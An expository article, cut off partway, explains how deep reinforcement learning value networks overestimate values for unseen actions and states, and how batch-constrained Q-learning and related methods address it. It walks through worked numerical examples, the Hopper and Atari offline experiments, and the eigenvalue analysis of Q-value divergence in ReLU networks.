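# Extrapolation error and spurious high value at unvisited states in deep reinforcement learning

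## How a value network comes to score situations it has never seen

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Many agents rely on a value function, which predicts future reward, and in deep reinforcement learning this function is a neural network. The network learns from situations that the agent or an earlier one has recorded, but it outputs a value for any situation, including those unlike any in the record. Extrapolation error is the error in a value estimate for a state or action that the training data cover poorly or not at all. It might do little harm on its own, but an agent that picks whatever has the highest predicted value will tend to pick overestimates, and the common training methods then copy those errors into the values of situations that the data do cover.

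### States, actions and values

In the standard description, given in Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a state s takes an action a at each time step. The environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from a given moment on. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

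The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following the policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy after that. An agent with good Q-values can act well without a model of its environment by taking the available action with the highest Q-value. When actions are continuous, as with the torques of a robot's motors, the agent can't compare them all, so designers usually train a second network, the actor, to propose an action. The network that estimates value is called the critic, and training shifts the actor toward actions the critic scores highly.

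One could learn values by waiting for the end of each attempt and noting the return. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After every step it compares the old prediction for (s, a) with a target built from the reward just received and the prediction for the next state, and it moves the old prediction part of the way there. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

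where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. This is the Bellman target, and one such update is a backup. Only r in it is an observation. The rest is the network's own prediction, and training an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

Each step produces a transition (s, a, r, s′), which most deep agents store in a replay buffer and sample at random for training. An on-policy method learns about the policy that is collecting the data, while an off-policy method learns about one policy from actions that another chose. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the action with the highest estimated value in s′, whatever the agent actually did there. Off-policy agents normally keep adding to the buffer as they train, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent gets a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment until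 training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the tutorial that gives these definitions, uses medicine as an example, since nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients but hospitals hold plenty of treatment histories. The policy or mixture of policies that collected the dataset is called the behavior policy. Its support in a state is the set of actions that it takes there with non-zero probability.

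### Why the network always has an answer

A value network is a formula with adjustable weights that turns the numbers describing a state and an action into a single value. It returns a value for every input, including states and actions it was never trained on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target, summed over the recorded transitions. A state or action that never occurs in the record adds nothing to that sum. Many settings of the weights fit the record about equally well but give different values elsewhere. The setting that training reaches depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the order of the samples.

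The network's guesses are often good, because an action very close to a recorded one usually has a similar value. Large problems have far too many states to visit one by one, and a network, unlike a table, can generalize from recorded states to others. But a close fit to the data doesn't guarantee good values away from it, and the values there can be terrible. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

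Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) give a small demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. The states lie on a line from −6 to 6, and each has ten actions with the same known value. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at whole-number states, leaving out a different pair of neighboring states each time. There was no noise or bootstrapping. Sixth-degree polynomials were too inflexible to match even the sampled points. Ninth-degree polynomials matched them but had larger errors at the unsampled states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. Every sample included both ends of the line, so these errors arose between data points rather than beyond them.

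### One backup with numbers

Suppose the dataset contains a transition with r = 1 that leads to a state s′, and let γ = 0.9. In s′ the behavior policy always took the same action, which has a true value of 10, and the network has learned that value correctly. A second action was available but never taken. Its true value is 0 (perhaps it tips the robot over), but the network happens to predict 14.

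The target should be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the maximum is 14, so the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6.

Training now pulls the network toward 13.6 for a state and action that are in the dataset. The error began at an action without data and has spread to one with data, where the network will fit the wrong target as closely as it would fit the correct one. One step further back, with another reward of 1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 13.6 = 13.24, when it should again be 10. Discounting reduces the error by a tenth at each step, so a single error fades as it spreads, but it does lasting damage if new errors keep adding to it.

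If the network had instead underestimated the untried action's value, predicting −14, the maximum would have stayed at 10 and the target would have been correct.

### Maximization bias and double Q-learning

That asymmetry applies even when every action has data. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) described it in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Even if the errors in the estimates average zero, the maximum is too high on average because it tends to pick an estimate that is too high. For n equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they showed that the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver later proved a lower bound that holds whatever the source of the errors. If the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest of them exceeds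 the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of the largest estimate is about 1.54. If the same thing happens at every backup, the accumulated bias B settles where B = γ(B + 1.54), so B = 1.54γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the result is an overestimate of about 152, meaning that the value estimate is above the return the agent would actually obtain by that amount.

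This calculation is a worst case because it assumes new errors of the same size at every backup and ten equally good actions in every state. Thrun and Schwartz expected conditions close to that in navigation, where several small movements lead to places of about equal merit, and much less bias in games, where good moves are few and stand out. In their own navigation experiment, a simulated robot with five actions earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for a collision. With one type of network, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. Even with their most successful approximator, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98.

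Overestimating values does not always make an agent act worse. If every value rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change. The deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned Atari games from screen images, overestimated its values in all 49 games that van Hasselt and colleagues examined, yet it still played Pong optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, however, its scores dropped just as its value estimates began to rise sharply. Uneven errors change which action looks best, and bootstrapping spreads the wrong ranking to earlier states.

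The standard repair comes from van Hasselt, whose *Double Q-learning* (2010) traces the bias to using the same estimates both to select the best action and to evaluate it. The paper relates this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize. Double Q-learning keeps two Q-functions, A and B, and each new experience updates only one of them, chosen at random. To update A, the algorithm finds the action with the highest A value in s′ and uses B's estimate of that action's value. If B's errors are independent of A's, B is no more likely to overestimate an action because A does. In the example with ten actions whose true value is 0, the expected estimate falls from 1.54 to 0. The method can also underestimate. When actions differ in true value, the action with the highest A value is sometimes an inferior one, and B's estimate of it, though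 unbiased, is on average lower than the value of the best action.

For deep networks, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver made the second function an older copy of the same network, which DQN already kept for other reasons. Correcting the bias this way raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%.

Double Q-learning does not help much with an action that has no data. In the earlier example, one network, A, scores an untried action at 14. A selects the action and B supplies its value, but B has no data on the action either. If B's estimate is 12, the target is 11.8. Even if B happens to output the true value of 0, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 instead of the correct 10, because A still selected the wrong action. Separating selection from evaluation removes the upward bias that comes from picking the highest of several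 estimates when each is right on average, but nothing makes an estimate right on average without observations. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data, may also err in the same direction. Van Hasselt's proof that double Q-learning reaches the true values assumes a lookup table and a policy that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A fixed dataset cannot contain infinitely many trials, and it usually lacks even one trial of every action in every state.

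Bootstrapping from a network is also risky because updating one value shifts others, including the one used in the target. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad" because together they can make values grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two states that share one weight w. The first state has value w and leads to the second, which has value 2w. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. Updating only the first state changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w, so for any γ above 0.5 each update pushes w further from zero. An agent learning on-policy would also update the second state whenever it got there, often enough to pull w back. In tests on 57 Atari games, clipped rewards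 and γ = 0.99 meant that no true value could be above 100, yet estimates passed that limit in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates frequently climbed beyond a million, then usually came back below 100, and none became infinite. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) presents the triad as a reason to prefer on-policy learning, but an offline agent cannot learn on-policy.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

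Accounts of extrapolation error often conflate errors at unrecorded states with errors on unrecorded actions at recorded states. In the Bellman target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the state s′ comes from a recorded transition, but the action a′ comes from the maximum or from the actor, and may be one that the behavior policy never took. Offline training therefore evaluates the critic only at recorded states, though sometimes on unrecorded actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) state in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training suffers from a shift in actions but not from a shift in states. The critic could assign absurd values to unrecorded states without any of those values entering a target directly.

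The critic's errors on unseen actions do harm during training, and optimization makes it worse because the actor is trained to find actions that the critic scores highly. If the critic overrates an untried action, the actor will drift toward it. An agent that was still collecting data would try the action, receive a poor return and correct the value. Levine and colleagues note that in offline training the errors remain and accumulate from one round to the next, as they did for agents trained on recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

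To do better than the behavior policy, the trained policy must act differently, so when it runs it reaches states that the dataset does not contain. A mistake in one of these states can lead to more mistakes. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result for imitation learning, where the agent copies optimal actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in its data. Over H steps, the best available bound on its number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the agent can also gather states by running its own policy and learn the correct actions for them, the bound grows with Hε instead. For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the first term is 100, equivalent to a mistake at every step, and the second is 1.

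Overrated actions and unfamiliar states are connected, since taking an overrated action can easily lead to an unfamiliar state. Keeping the policy close to the behavior policy therefore limits both, though it limits the states much less tightly. In the bound that Levine and colleagues cite, and call very loose, a deviation of ε in the actions allows a deviation in the states on the order of ε/(1 − γ)², and at γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 10,000. Restricting actions also doesn't help when the environment changes and produces a state that no recorded action could have led to.

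Recorded states protect training, but they don't protect every use of a value function. A program that plans ahead uses its value network to score positions it has not reached, then decides which of them to steer toward. The maximum is then taken over unseen states as well, and it favors the overrated ones, just as it favored the untried action that scored 14 but was worth 0.

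## Agents trained on a fixed dataset, and batch-constrained Q-learning

The untried action that scored 14 was invented, but the same kind of error can ruin the training of a real agent. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated this on simulated robots and introduced the term extrapolation error. As a fix, they proposed letting the agent consider only actions similar to those in its dataset.

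### The Hopper experiments

Hopper is a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent sets the robot's joint torques and earns reward for moving it forward and keeping it upright. Fujimoto and colleagues used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method. Its critic learns from the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), which uses the action π(s′) that the actor proposes in s′ instead of taking the maximum over actions.

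Each experiment involved two agents. A behavioral agent acted in the simulator and recorded its transitions. An offline agent, starting from its own random weights, learned from that record with the same algorithm and added no experience of its own. The experiments differed in how the behavioral agent collected the data:

- Final buffer: the behavioral agent trained from scratch for one million time steps, with strong Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.5), added to its actions for exploration. The offline agent then trained on all the stored transitions.
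- Concurrent: both agents trained side by side for one million steps on the same growing buffer, which the behavioral agent filled using milder noise, N(0, 0.1).
- Imitation: an already trained DDPG agent served as an expert and recorded one million transitions without noise.

Every 5,000 steps, the researchers measured the offline agent's average return over ten episodes. They also checked its critic by running the agent's current policy from 100 recorded state-action pairs to the end of the episode and comparing the returns with the critic's estimates.

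Trained on the final buffer, the offline agent performed far worse than the behavioral agent had, and its critic overestimated the true values, even though the buffer's large and varied set of states and actions should suit an off-policy method. It failed worst on the expert's data, where it learned no meaningful behavior and its value estimates diverged. An expert without noise takes only one action in each state, so the data contain no evidence about other actions. An untrained actor proposes those other actions from the start, and the targets use the critic's unsupported estimates of their values.

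In the concurrent experiment, poor data can't be the whole explanation, because the behavioral agent learned from the same buffer at the same time. The offline agent still did notably worse, and its value estimates were consistently higher. The two agents differed only in their initial weights and in which of them controlled the robot. The behavioral agent tried the actions that its own critic overrated, so their disappointing results entered the buffer. The offline agent's critic overrated other actions, and unless the behavioral agent happened to try those too, nothing in the buffer contradicted the estimates. (Later "tandem" experiments on Atari games studied this effect more closely.)

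An agent that collects its own data can correct extrapolation errors only after they occur. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports such errors in an agent learning this way on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The critic received many additional inputs computed from the state and action together. The critic's value estimates sometimes jumped, and the agent's returns dropped sharply at the same moments. New experience would eventually correct the estimates, so the method only had to limit the errors until then. It clips the value in each target to the range of values the critic gave to recorded state-action pairs.

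### Three sources of error

Fujimoto and colleagues (2018) attribute extrapolation error to a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would visit, and they name three sources of the error.

Absent data is the case described so far, in which the dataset contains nothing near (s′, π(s′)).

Model bias arises when the environment is random. The correct target for a state-action pair (s, a) averages over every possible next state, weighted by its probability, but the dataset contains only the next states that were recorded. If action a was recorded three times in state s, the estimated target averages those three outcomes, however unusual they were.

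Training mismatch can occur even with enough data. Training normally samples transitions uniformly, so the network best fits the state-action pairs that the behavior policy visited most. If a pair makes up one transition in 10,000, a large error on it adds little to the total loss, yet the new policy may choose that pair all the time. Giving more weight to pairs that the new policy prefers would help only if the dataset contains them.

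Hopper's physics are deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result), so model bias cannot explain much of the failure there.

### Gaps in a lookup table

The problem can appear even without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues analyze Q-learning with a lookup table, in which every state-action pair has its own entry and updating one entry doesn't change the others. They call the dataset a batch, B, and show that Q-learning on B converges to the optimal values of a different environment, M_B. In M_B, a recorded action leads to each next state as often as it did in the data. An unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial table entry. Training never updates that entry, but the maximum in the target can still select it.

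A two-state environment from the same paper makes this concrete. Action a₀ leads to state s₀ and action a₁ leads to state s₁, whichever state the agent is in. The only reward is 1, for taking a₁ in s₀. The best policy alternates between the states and collects the reward every second step. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are

Q(s₀, a₁) = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26
Q(s₁, a₀) = 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74

Suppose the batch contains exactly these two transitions, so the data come from an optimal policy. Suppose also that every table entry starts at 0, except that the untried pair (s₁, a₁) starts at 10. That entry stays at 10, and the others converge to

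Q(s₀, a₁) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
Q(s₁, a₀) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

From s₀ the agent takes a₁ and receives a reward of 1. In s₁ it chooses a₁, with an estimated value of 10, over a₀, with an estimated value of 9, so it stays in s₁ forever without further reward. The predicted return from s₀ is 10, but the actual return is 1. The same policy would be optimal in M_B, where taking a₁ in s₁ would end the episode with a reward of 10.

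Setting every initial entry to 0 would prevent the failure in this example. With a network, designers can't fix the values for untried actions in advance, because those values change whenever training changes the shared weights. A network that could not distinguish s₀ from s₁ would give a₁ the same value in both. The target for that value would be 1 + 0.9 × Q(a₁), and the value would settle at 10, so the same wrong values would appear even without an unlucky starting entry.

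Fujimoto and colleagues also used this environment to show that correct values for every recorded pair are not enough if the agent can still choose unrecorded ones. Their example was kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates a pair's value from recorded transitions with the same action in similar states. Its targets use only recorded pairs, and it learns the correct values for them, 5.26 and 4.74. But the batch has only one example of each action, so when the agent has to act, the method assigns 5.26 to a₁ and 4.74 to a₀ in both states. The agent therefore always takes a₁ and gets stuck in s₁.

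The size of the error follows from a recursion. Let ε(s, a) be the true value of a policy π minus the value it has in M_B, so that overestimates are negative. Let p be the true probability of each next state and p_B its frequency in the batch. For a policy that picks one action per state,

ε(s, a) = Σ (p − p_B)[r + γQ_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p ε(s′, π(s′))

where both sums run over next states s′. The first sum is new error, caused by wrong transition probabilities at (s, a) itself. The second is error inherited from later states. In the example, the agent always takes a₁. At (s₁, a₁), the true environment leads back to s₁, which contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9, while M_B pays 10 and stops. The new error is −1. Since the agent returns to the same pair, ε = −1 + 0.9ε, which gives −10. At (s₀, a₁), where the batch is correct, there is no new error, but the pair inherits 0.9 × (−10) = −9. That is the difference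 between the actual return of 1 and the predicted 10.

### What the theorems guarantee

Extrapolation error is zero for every possible reward function only if the batch gives the right transition probabilities for every state-action pair the policy visits. In a deterministic environment, one observation of a pair is enough, because the pair has only one possible outcome. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if every state-action pair it visits is in the batch. Their Theorem 2 states that in a deterministic environment, the batch gives a policy's value without error for all reward functions if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. Such a policy exists if the batch includes the starting state and is "coherent", meaning that every next state in it also appears as a state with a recorded action, unless the episode ends there. A batch of complete episodes is always coherent.

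The corresponding algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL), changes only the maximum in the Bellman target, taking it over the actions recorded in s′ instead of over all actions. In the example, the value of 10 never appears in a target, the two recorded values converge to 5.26 and 4.74, and the agent alternates as it should. Theorem 4 states that BCQL finds the best batch-constrained policy if the environment is deterministic, the batch is coherent, and the usual conditions on learning rates and sampling hold. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, it doesn't need to try every action in every state. The resulting policy can be better than any single recorded episode, although BCQL cannot find a good action that was never recorded. If one episode starts well and another ends well, and they pass through a common state, BCQL can join the good parts.

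The guarantee fails in random environments because a recorded action may have had a lucky outcome. Suppose a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1, while a safe action pays 2. If the batch contains one gamble and it won, its estimated value is 10, so BCQL will choose it. The constraint allows this because the gamble is in the data.

In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) built two small environments with rare transitions in which this kind of error makes BCQL fail. They used a version of BCQL that excludes actions below a minimum probability in each state. This filter doesn't depend on how rare the state is, so an action taken on every visit to a state passes even if the data contain only one visit. In one environment, collecting more data initially made the existing methods fail more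 often, because rare transitions began to appear and the methods treated them as reliable. Only very large samples fixed this. Liu and colleagues instead required the state and action together to be common enough in the data, and assigned every other pair a value of 0, the lowest possible in their setting. Their versions of the methods found the optimal policy in both environments.

### From the table to BCQ

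With continuous states and actions, an agent almost never meets the same state-action pair twice, so a literal batch constraint would be useless. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the version for neural networks, instead requires pairs to be similar to those in the data. It trains four networks: a generative model of actions, a perturbation network and two critics. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), BCQ computes the target in the following steps.

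1. The generative model proposes n actions for s′. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs into a few random numbers and to reconstruct them. Here the input is a recorded action together with its state. After training, the network can turn fresh random numbers and a state into an action of the kind the behavior policy took there. Fujimoto and colleagues used n = 10 and kept the random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 to discourage unusual proposals.
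2. The perturbation network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ in either direction. It learns to make adjustments that raise the critic's score, so it works like a DDPG actor confined to a small region. Without it, BCQ would need many more samples to find the best action near the data.
3. Both critics score each adjusted action, and BCQ combines the scores as λ × (the lower) + (1 − λ) × (the higher), with λ = 0.75.
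4. The highest combined score among the n actions, multiplied by γ and added to r, becomes the target for both critics.

When BCQ acts, it again draws ten proposals, adjusts them and takes the one that one of the critics scores highest.

The weighted minimum lowers the value of actions for which the critics' estimates differ. If the estimates for an action are 8 and 12, its combined value is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9. An action with estimates of 9.5 and 10 has a combined value of 9.625, so it is chosen over the first even though its average is lower. The estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the rule steers the policy away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states. The generative model can't do this alone because it only models which actions are typical for a given state.

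The settings n and Φ determine how far BCQ can depart from the data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it takes whatever action the generative model proposes, which is behavioral cloning, or copying the recorded actions. If Φ covers the full range of actions and n grows without limit, BCQ searches the entire action space for the highest value and becomes ordinary Q-learning. Increasing n is risky even at Φ = 0, because the generative model can propose actions unlike those in the data. If 1% of proposals are of this kind, a set of ten contains at least one about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 about 63% of the time. BCQ will select such an action if the critic overrates it enough to give it the highest value in the set.

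Fujimoto and colleagues found that, on the expert data, increasing Φ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. There is little reason to deviate from an expert's actions, so this test shows the harm a large Φ can do but not its possible benefit. Some freedom to deviate should help when the dataset includes exploratory actions, a few of which are better than the usual ones.

### Results, and what BCQ does with bad demonstrations

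The experiments compared BCQ with DDPG, behavioral cloning and a version of DQN that divided each torque into ten levels, on three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. With the same hyperparameters throughout, BCQ matched or beat the behavioral agent on every dataset, and its value estimates stayed stable. It also beat the other methods on all but the expert data, where cloning did best.

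A fourth dataset, "imperfect demonstrations", tested whether BCQ could do more than copy the data. It contained 100,000 transitions from an expert, with 30% of the actions chosen at random and Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.3), added to the rest. Cloning did poorly because it copies mistakes along with good actions, and DDPG and DQN also did poorly. BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator after few training steps. Its generative model limited the choice to actions like the recorded ones, and its critics could distinguish good actions from bad because they had data on both.

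After slight changes to its settings, BCQ's value estimates on the concurrent HalfCheetah task became unstable in some runs after 750,000 steps or more. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model, which BCQ relies on to keep its actions close to the data, had begun to propose actions unlike the data.

Later methods restricted the policy in other ways. BEAR limits how far the actor's actions may differ in distribution from the recorded ones, and TD3+BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adds a cloning term to the actor's training. *Value Flows* (2025) still uses BCQ's central step, drawing candidate actions from a cloned policy and taking the one with the highest Q-value, and a method in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so in the training target as well. These newer methods use more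 expressive generative models, but scoring many candidates slows the agent when it acts. *Behavior-Flow Q-Gradient Transport* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the policy to propose a single action that already includes the critic's improvement.

### Success without a constraint on Atari

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary off-policy methods can often learn from fixed data, although the Hopper experiments had suggested they cannot. They trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved every transition, about 50 million per agent. They then trained new agents on this data alone, with no constraint on actions. The table gives the offline agents' median score over the games and the number of games in which they beat the fully trained original DQN. Scores are scaled so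 that random play is 0% and that DQN is 100%.

| Offline agent | Median score | Games better than DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimizer | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

QR-DQN predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. REM, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, trains many value estimates at once and mixes them with new random weights at each update. Neither method keeps the policy near the data. A large part of the gain came from replacing DQN's optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights, with a newer one, Adam.

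Agarwal and colleagues obtained these scores by testing their agents in the games throughout training and reporting the best result. Performance eventually declined with further training. Someone with only a dataset could not run these tests, so they would not know when to stop.

They also reran the final-buffer experiment on three MuJoCo robots. Offline DDPG again did badly. TD3, an improved version of DDPG that takes the lower of two critics' estimates, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data and did about as well as BCQ. Much of the original failure on that dataset therefore came from DDPG's weaknesses, so it doesn't show that every unconstrained method would fail there.

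On five games, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the fully trained DQN in most cases when they had a random 10% of the recorded episodes, but their performance collapsed with 1%, or about 500,000 transitions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, changed the source of the data instead. They trained a DQN agent partway, froze it and had it record 10 million transitions in each of nine games while making some random moves. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all performed poorly when trained on these data. Even QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally scored below the noisy policy that had collected the data.

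That dataset was about twice as large as the 10% sample on which QR-DQN and REM had succeeded, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The 10% sample came from every stage of DQN's training, so it included the results of many strategies and of many actions that the critic had overrated at the time. A frozen policy keeps repeating the same choices, so its data are less diverse. The two studies also differed in games and training details, but diversity is the most plausible reason for the different results.

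The frozen-policy benchmark also shows that a constraint can limit improvement on the frozen policy. A version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the frozen policy without its random moves. This version allows an action only if its estimated probability is more than 30% of the most likely action's. If a game has six actions and the policy moves at random 20% of the time, its preferred action has a probability of about 83% and each of the others about 3%, so usually only the preferred action qualifies. Fujimoto and colleagues described the result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

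Together, the Hopper and Atari results show that learning from fixed data can work, but that its success depends on whether the data include the actions a critic is likely to overrate. Varied data can correct those estimates during training, but if the data are narrow, the method has to keep untested actions out of its targets. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares both cases in simplified versions of Atari games. On expert data for Breakout, DQN scored 0.01 and BCQ 0.81. On the full training history of an agent in Space Invaders, DQN scored 1.29 and BCQ 1.25. Varied data were not always enough, since on the training history for Breakout, DQN scored only 0.39 and BCQ 0.98.

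A constraint can even hurt performance when the data were collected for variety. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, let simulated robots explore for a million steps without any task reward, then added a task's rewards to the recorded transitions. On these data, plain TD3 usually outperformed three methods designed for offline learning, including TD3+BC. Most of the recorded actions served no particular task, so staying close to them had little benefit, and the wide coverage probably reduced how much the critic had to extrapolate. Such exploration is only possible where mistakes do little harm. A hospital's treatment records come from doctors trying to choose well, and they resemble the frozen policy's data much more than the random explorer's.

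## Why the values of ReLU networks diverge, and what layer normalization changes

In the backup worked out earlier, discounting reduced a single error by a tenth at each step. Yet the offline Hopper agent's value estimates diverged on expert data, so something must have kept adding to the error. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this kind of growth to how a critic generalizes. Because of the shape a standard network takes outside its data, training that raises the value of a recorded action can raise the value of an unrecorded one even more. If the unrecorded action supplies the next target, the target rises faster than the prediction.

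### Straight lines outside the data

Most critics of this kind use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, in their hidden layers. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input. If the input keeps moving in a fixed direction, the units eventually stop switching, and the output is then linear in the distance moved.

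This argument only shows that the output becomes linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, along directions from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. For two-layer networks, they also proved that the slope approaches a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the pattern also appeared in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

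These networks therefore got quadratic, cosine and square-root functions wrong outside their training data. They extrapolated linear functions correctly, but only if the training data covered all directions. Holding one input constant in the data was enough to make this extrapolation fail.

The danger for a critic is a predicted value that slopes upward at the edge of the data. Suppose a torque can range from −1 to 1, but the recorded torques lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the predicted value rises by 2 for every 0.1 of torque near 0.5. If that slope continues, the predicted value will be 10 higher at a torque of 1 than at 0.5, with no data to support the difference.

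Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function such as GELU doesn't necessarily prevent divergence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

### How an update can raise its own target

A variant of the two-state example for the deadly triad shows the effect. There is again a single weight w, and the critic's prediction is w times a feature of the action. The recorded action has feature 1, and the action used to compute the target has feature 1.2 because it lies slightly farther out. Rewards are again 0, so w should be 0, but it starts slightly above 0.

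The prediction is w and the target is γ × 1.2w. At γ = 0.99, the target is 1.188w, which is higher than the prediction, so a training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

w + η(1.188w − w) = (1 + 0.188η)w

Each increase in the prediction raises the target by 1.188 times as much, so the gap widens. Yue and colleagues call this feedback self-excitation. With η = 0.1, the weight doubles about every 37 steps. At γ = 0.8, the target is 0.96w, and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.04η, so it shrinks toward 0. The weight grows only if γ is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

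For a real critic, which has many thousands of weights, the neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step at one input changes the output at another. The gradient at an input lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight, and the kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. If the kernel is large and positive, a step that raises the prediction at one input also raises it at the other. With a single weight, the gradients are the features, so the kernel of the recorded action with itself is 1 × 1 = 1, and its kernel with the target action is 1.2 × 1 = 1.2.

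Let X be all the recorded state-action pairs, and let X* be the next states paired with the actions that the critic scores highest there. G(X, X) is the table of kernels among the recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) is the table of kernels between the target pairs and the recorded pairs. The vector u holds the errors, each a prediction minus its target. One training step changes the predictions by −ηG(X, X)u and the values inside the targets by −ηG(X*, X)u. The new errors are therefore

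u′ = (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With one weight, A is 1.188 − 1 = 0.188.

For a larger matrix, the outcome depends on the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λ has a pattern of errors that A only scales by λ, so each training step multiplies that pattern by 1 + ηλ. If λ has a positive real part, the pattern grows. Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the errors also oscillate. Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue as a test for divergence and call it the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

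The formula also shows when training is safe from divergence. If the target actions are almost the same as the recorded ones, G(X*, X) nearly equals G(X, X), so A is close to (γ − 1)G(X, X), which shrinks the errors. In a lookup table, entries change independently, so an unrecorded target action contributes nothing to G(X*, X). Its value may be wrong, like the entry that stayed at 10 in the two-state example, but it cannot grow without bound.

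With a ReLU network, G(X*, X) can be very large. When the output along some direction is a straight line, a small change in slope changes the output more at greater distances. Yue and colleagues prove that the kernel between an input x and the more distant input λx grows in proportion to λ. In a two-layer network with two inputs, when the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changed, the prediction at (4, 4) changed about 4.5 times as much. The values of actions at the limit of their range therefore tend to rise the most with each update. These actions become the critic's highest-scoring ones, and their values go into the next targets.

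### Predicting when a network will collapse

To turn this into a forecast, Yue and colleagues assume that training reaches a steady state, in which the highest-scoring actions stop changing and the kernel changes only in overall size. They observed this steady state in all their robot and maze tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets.

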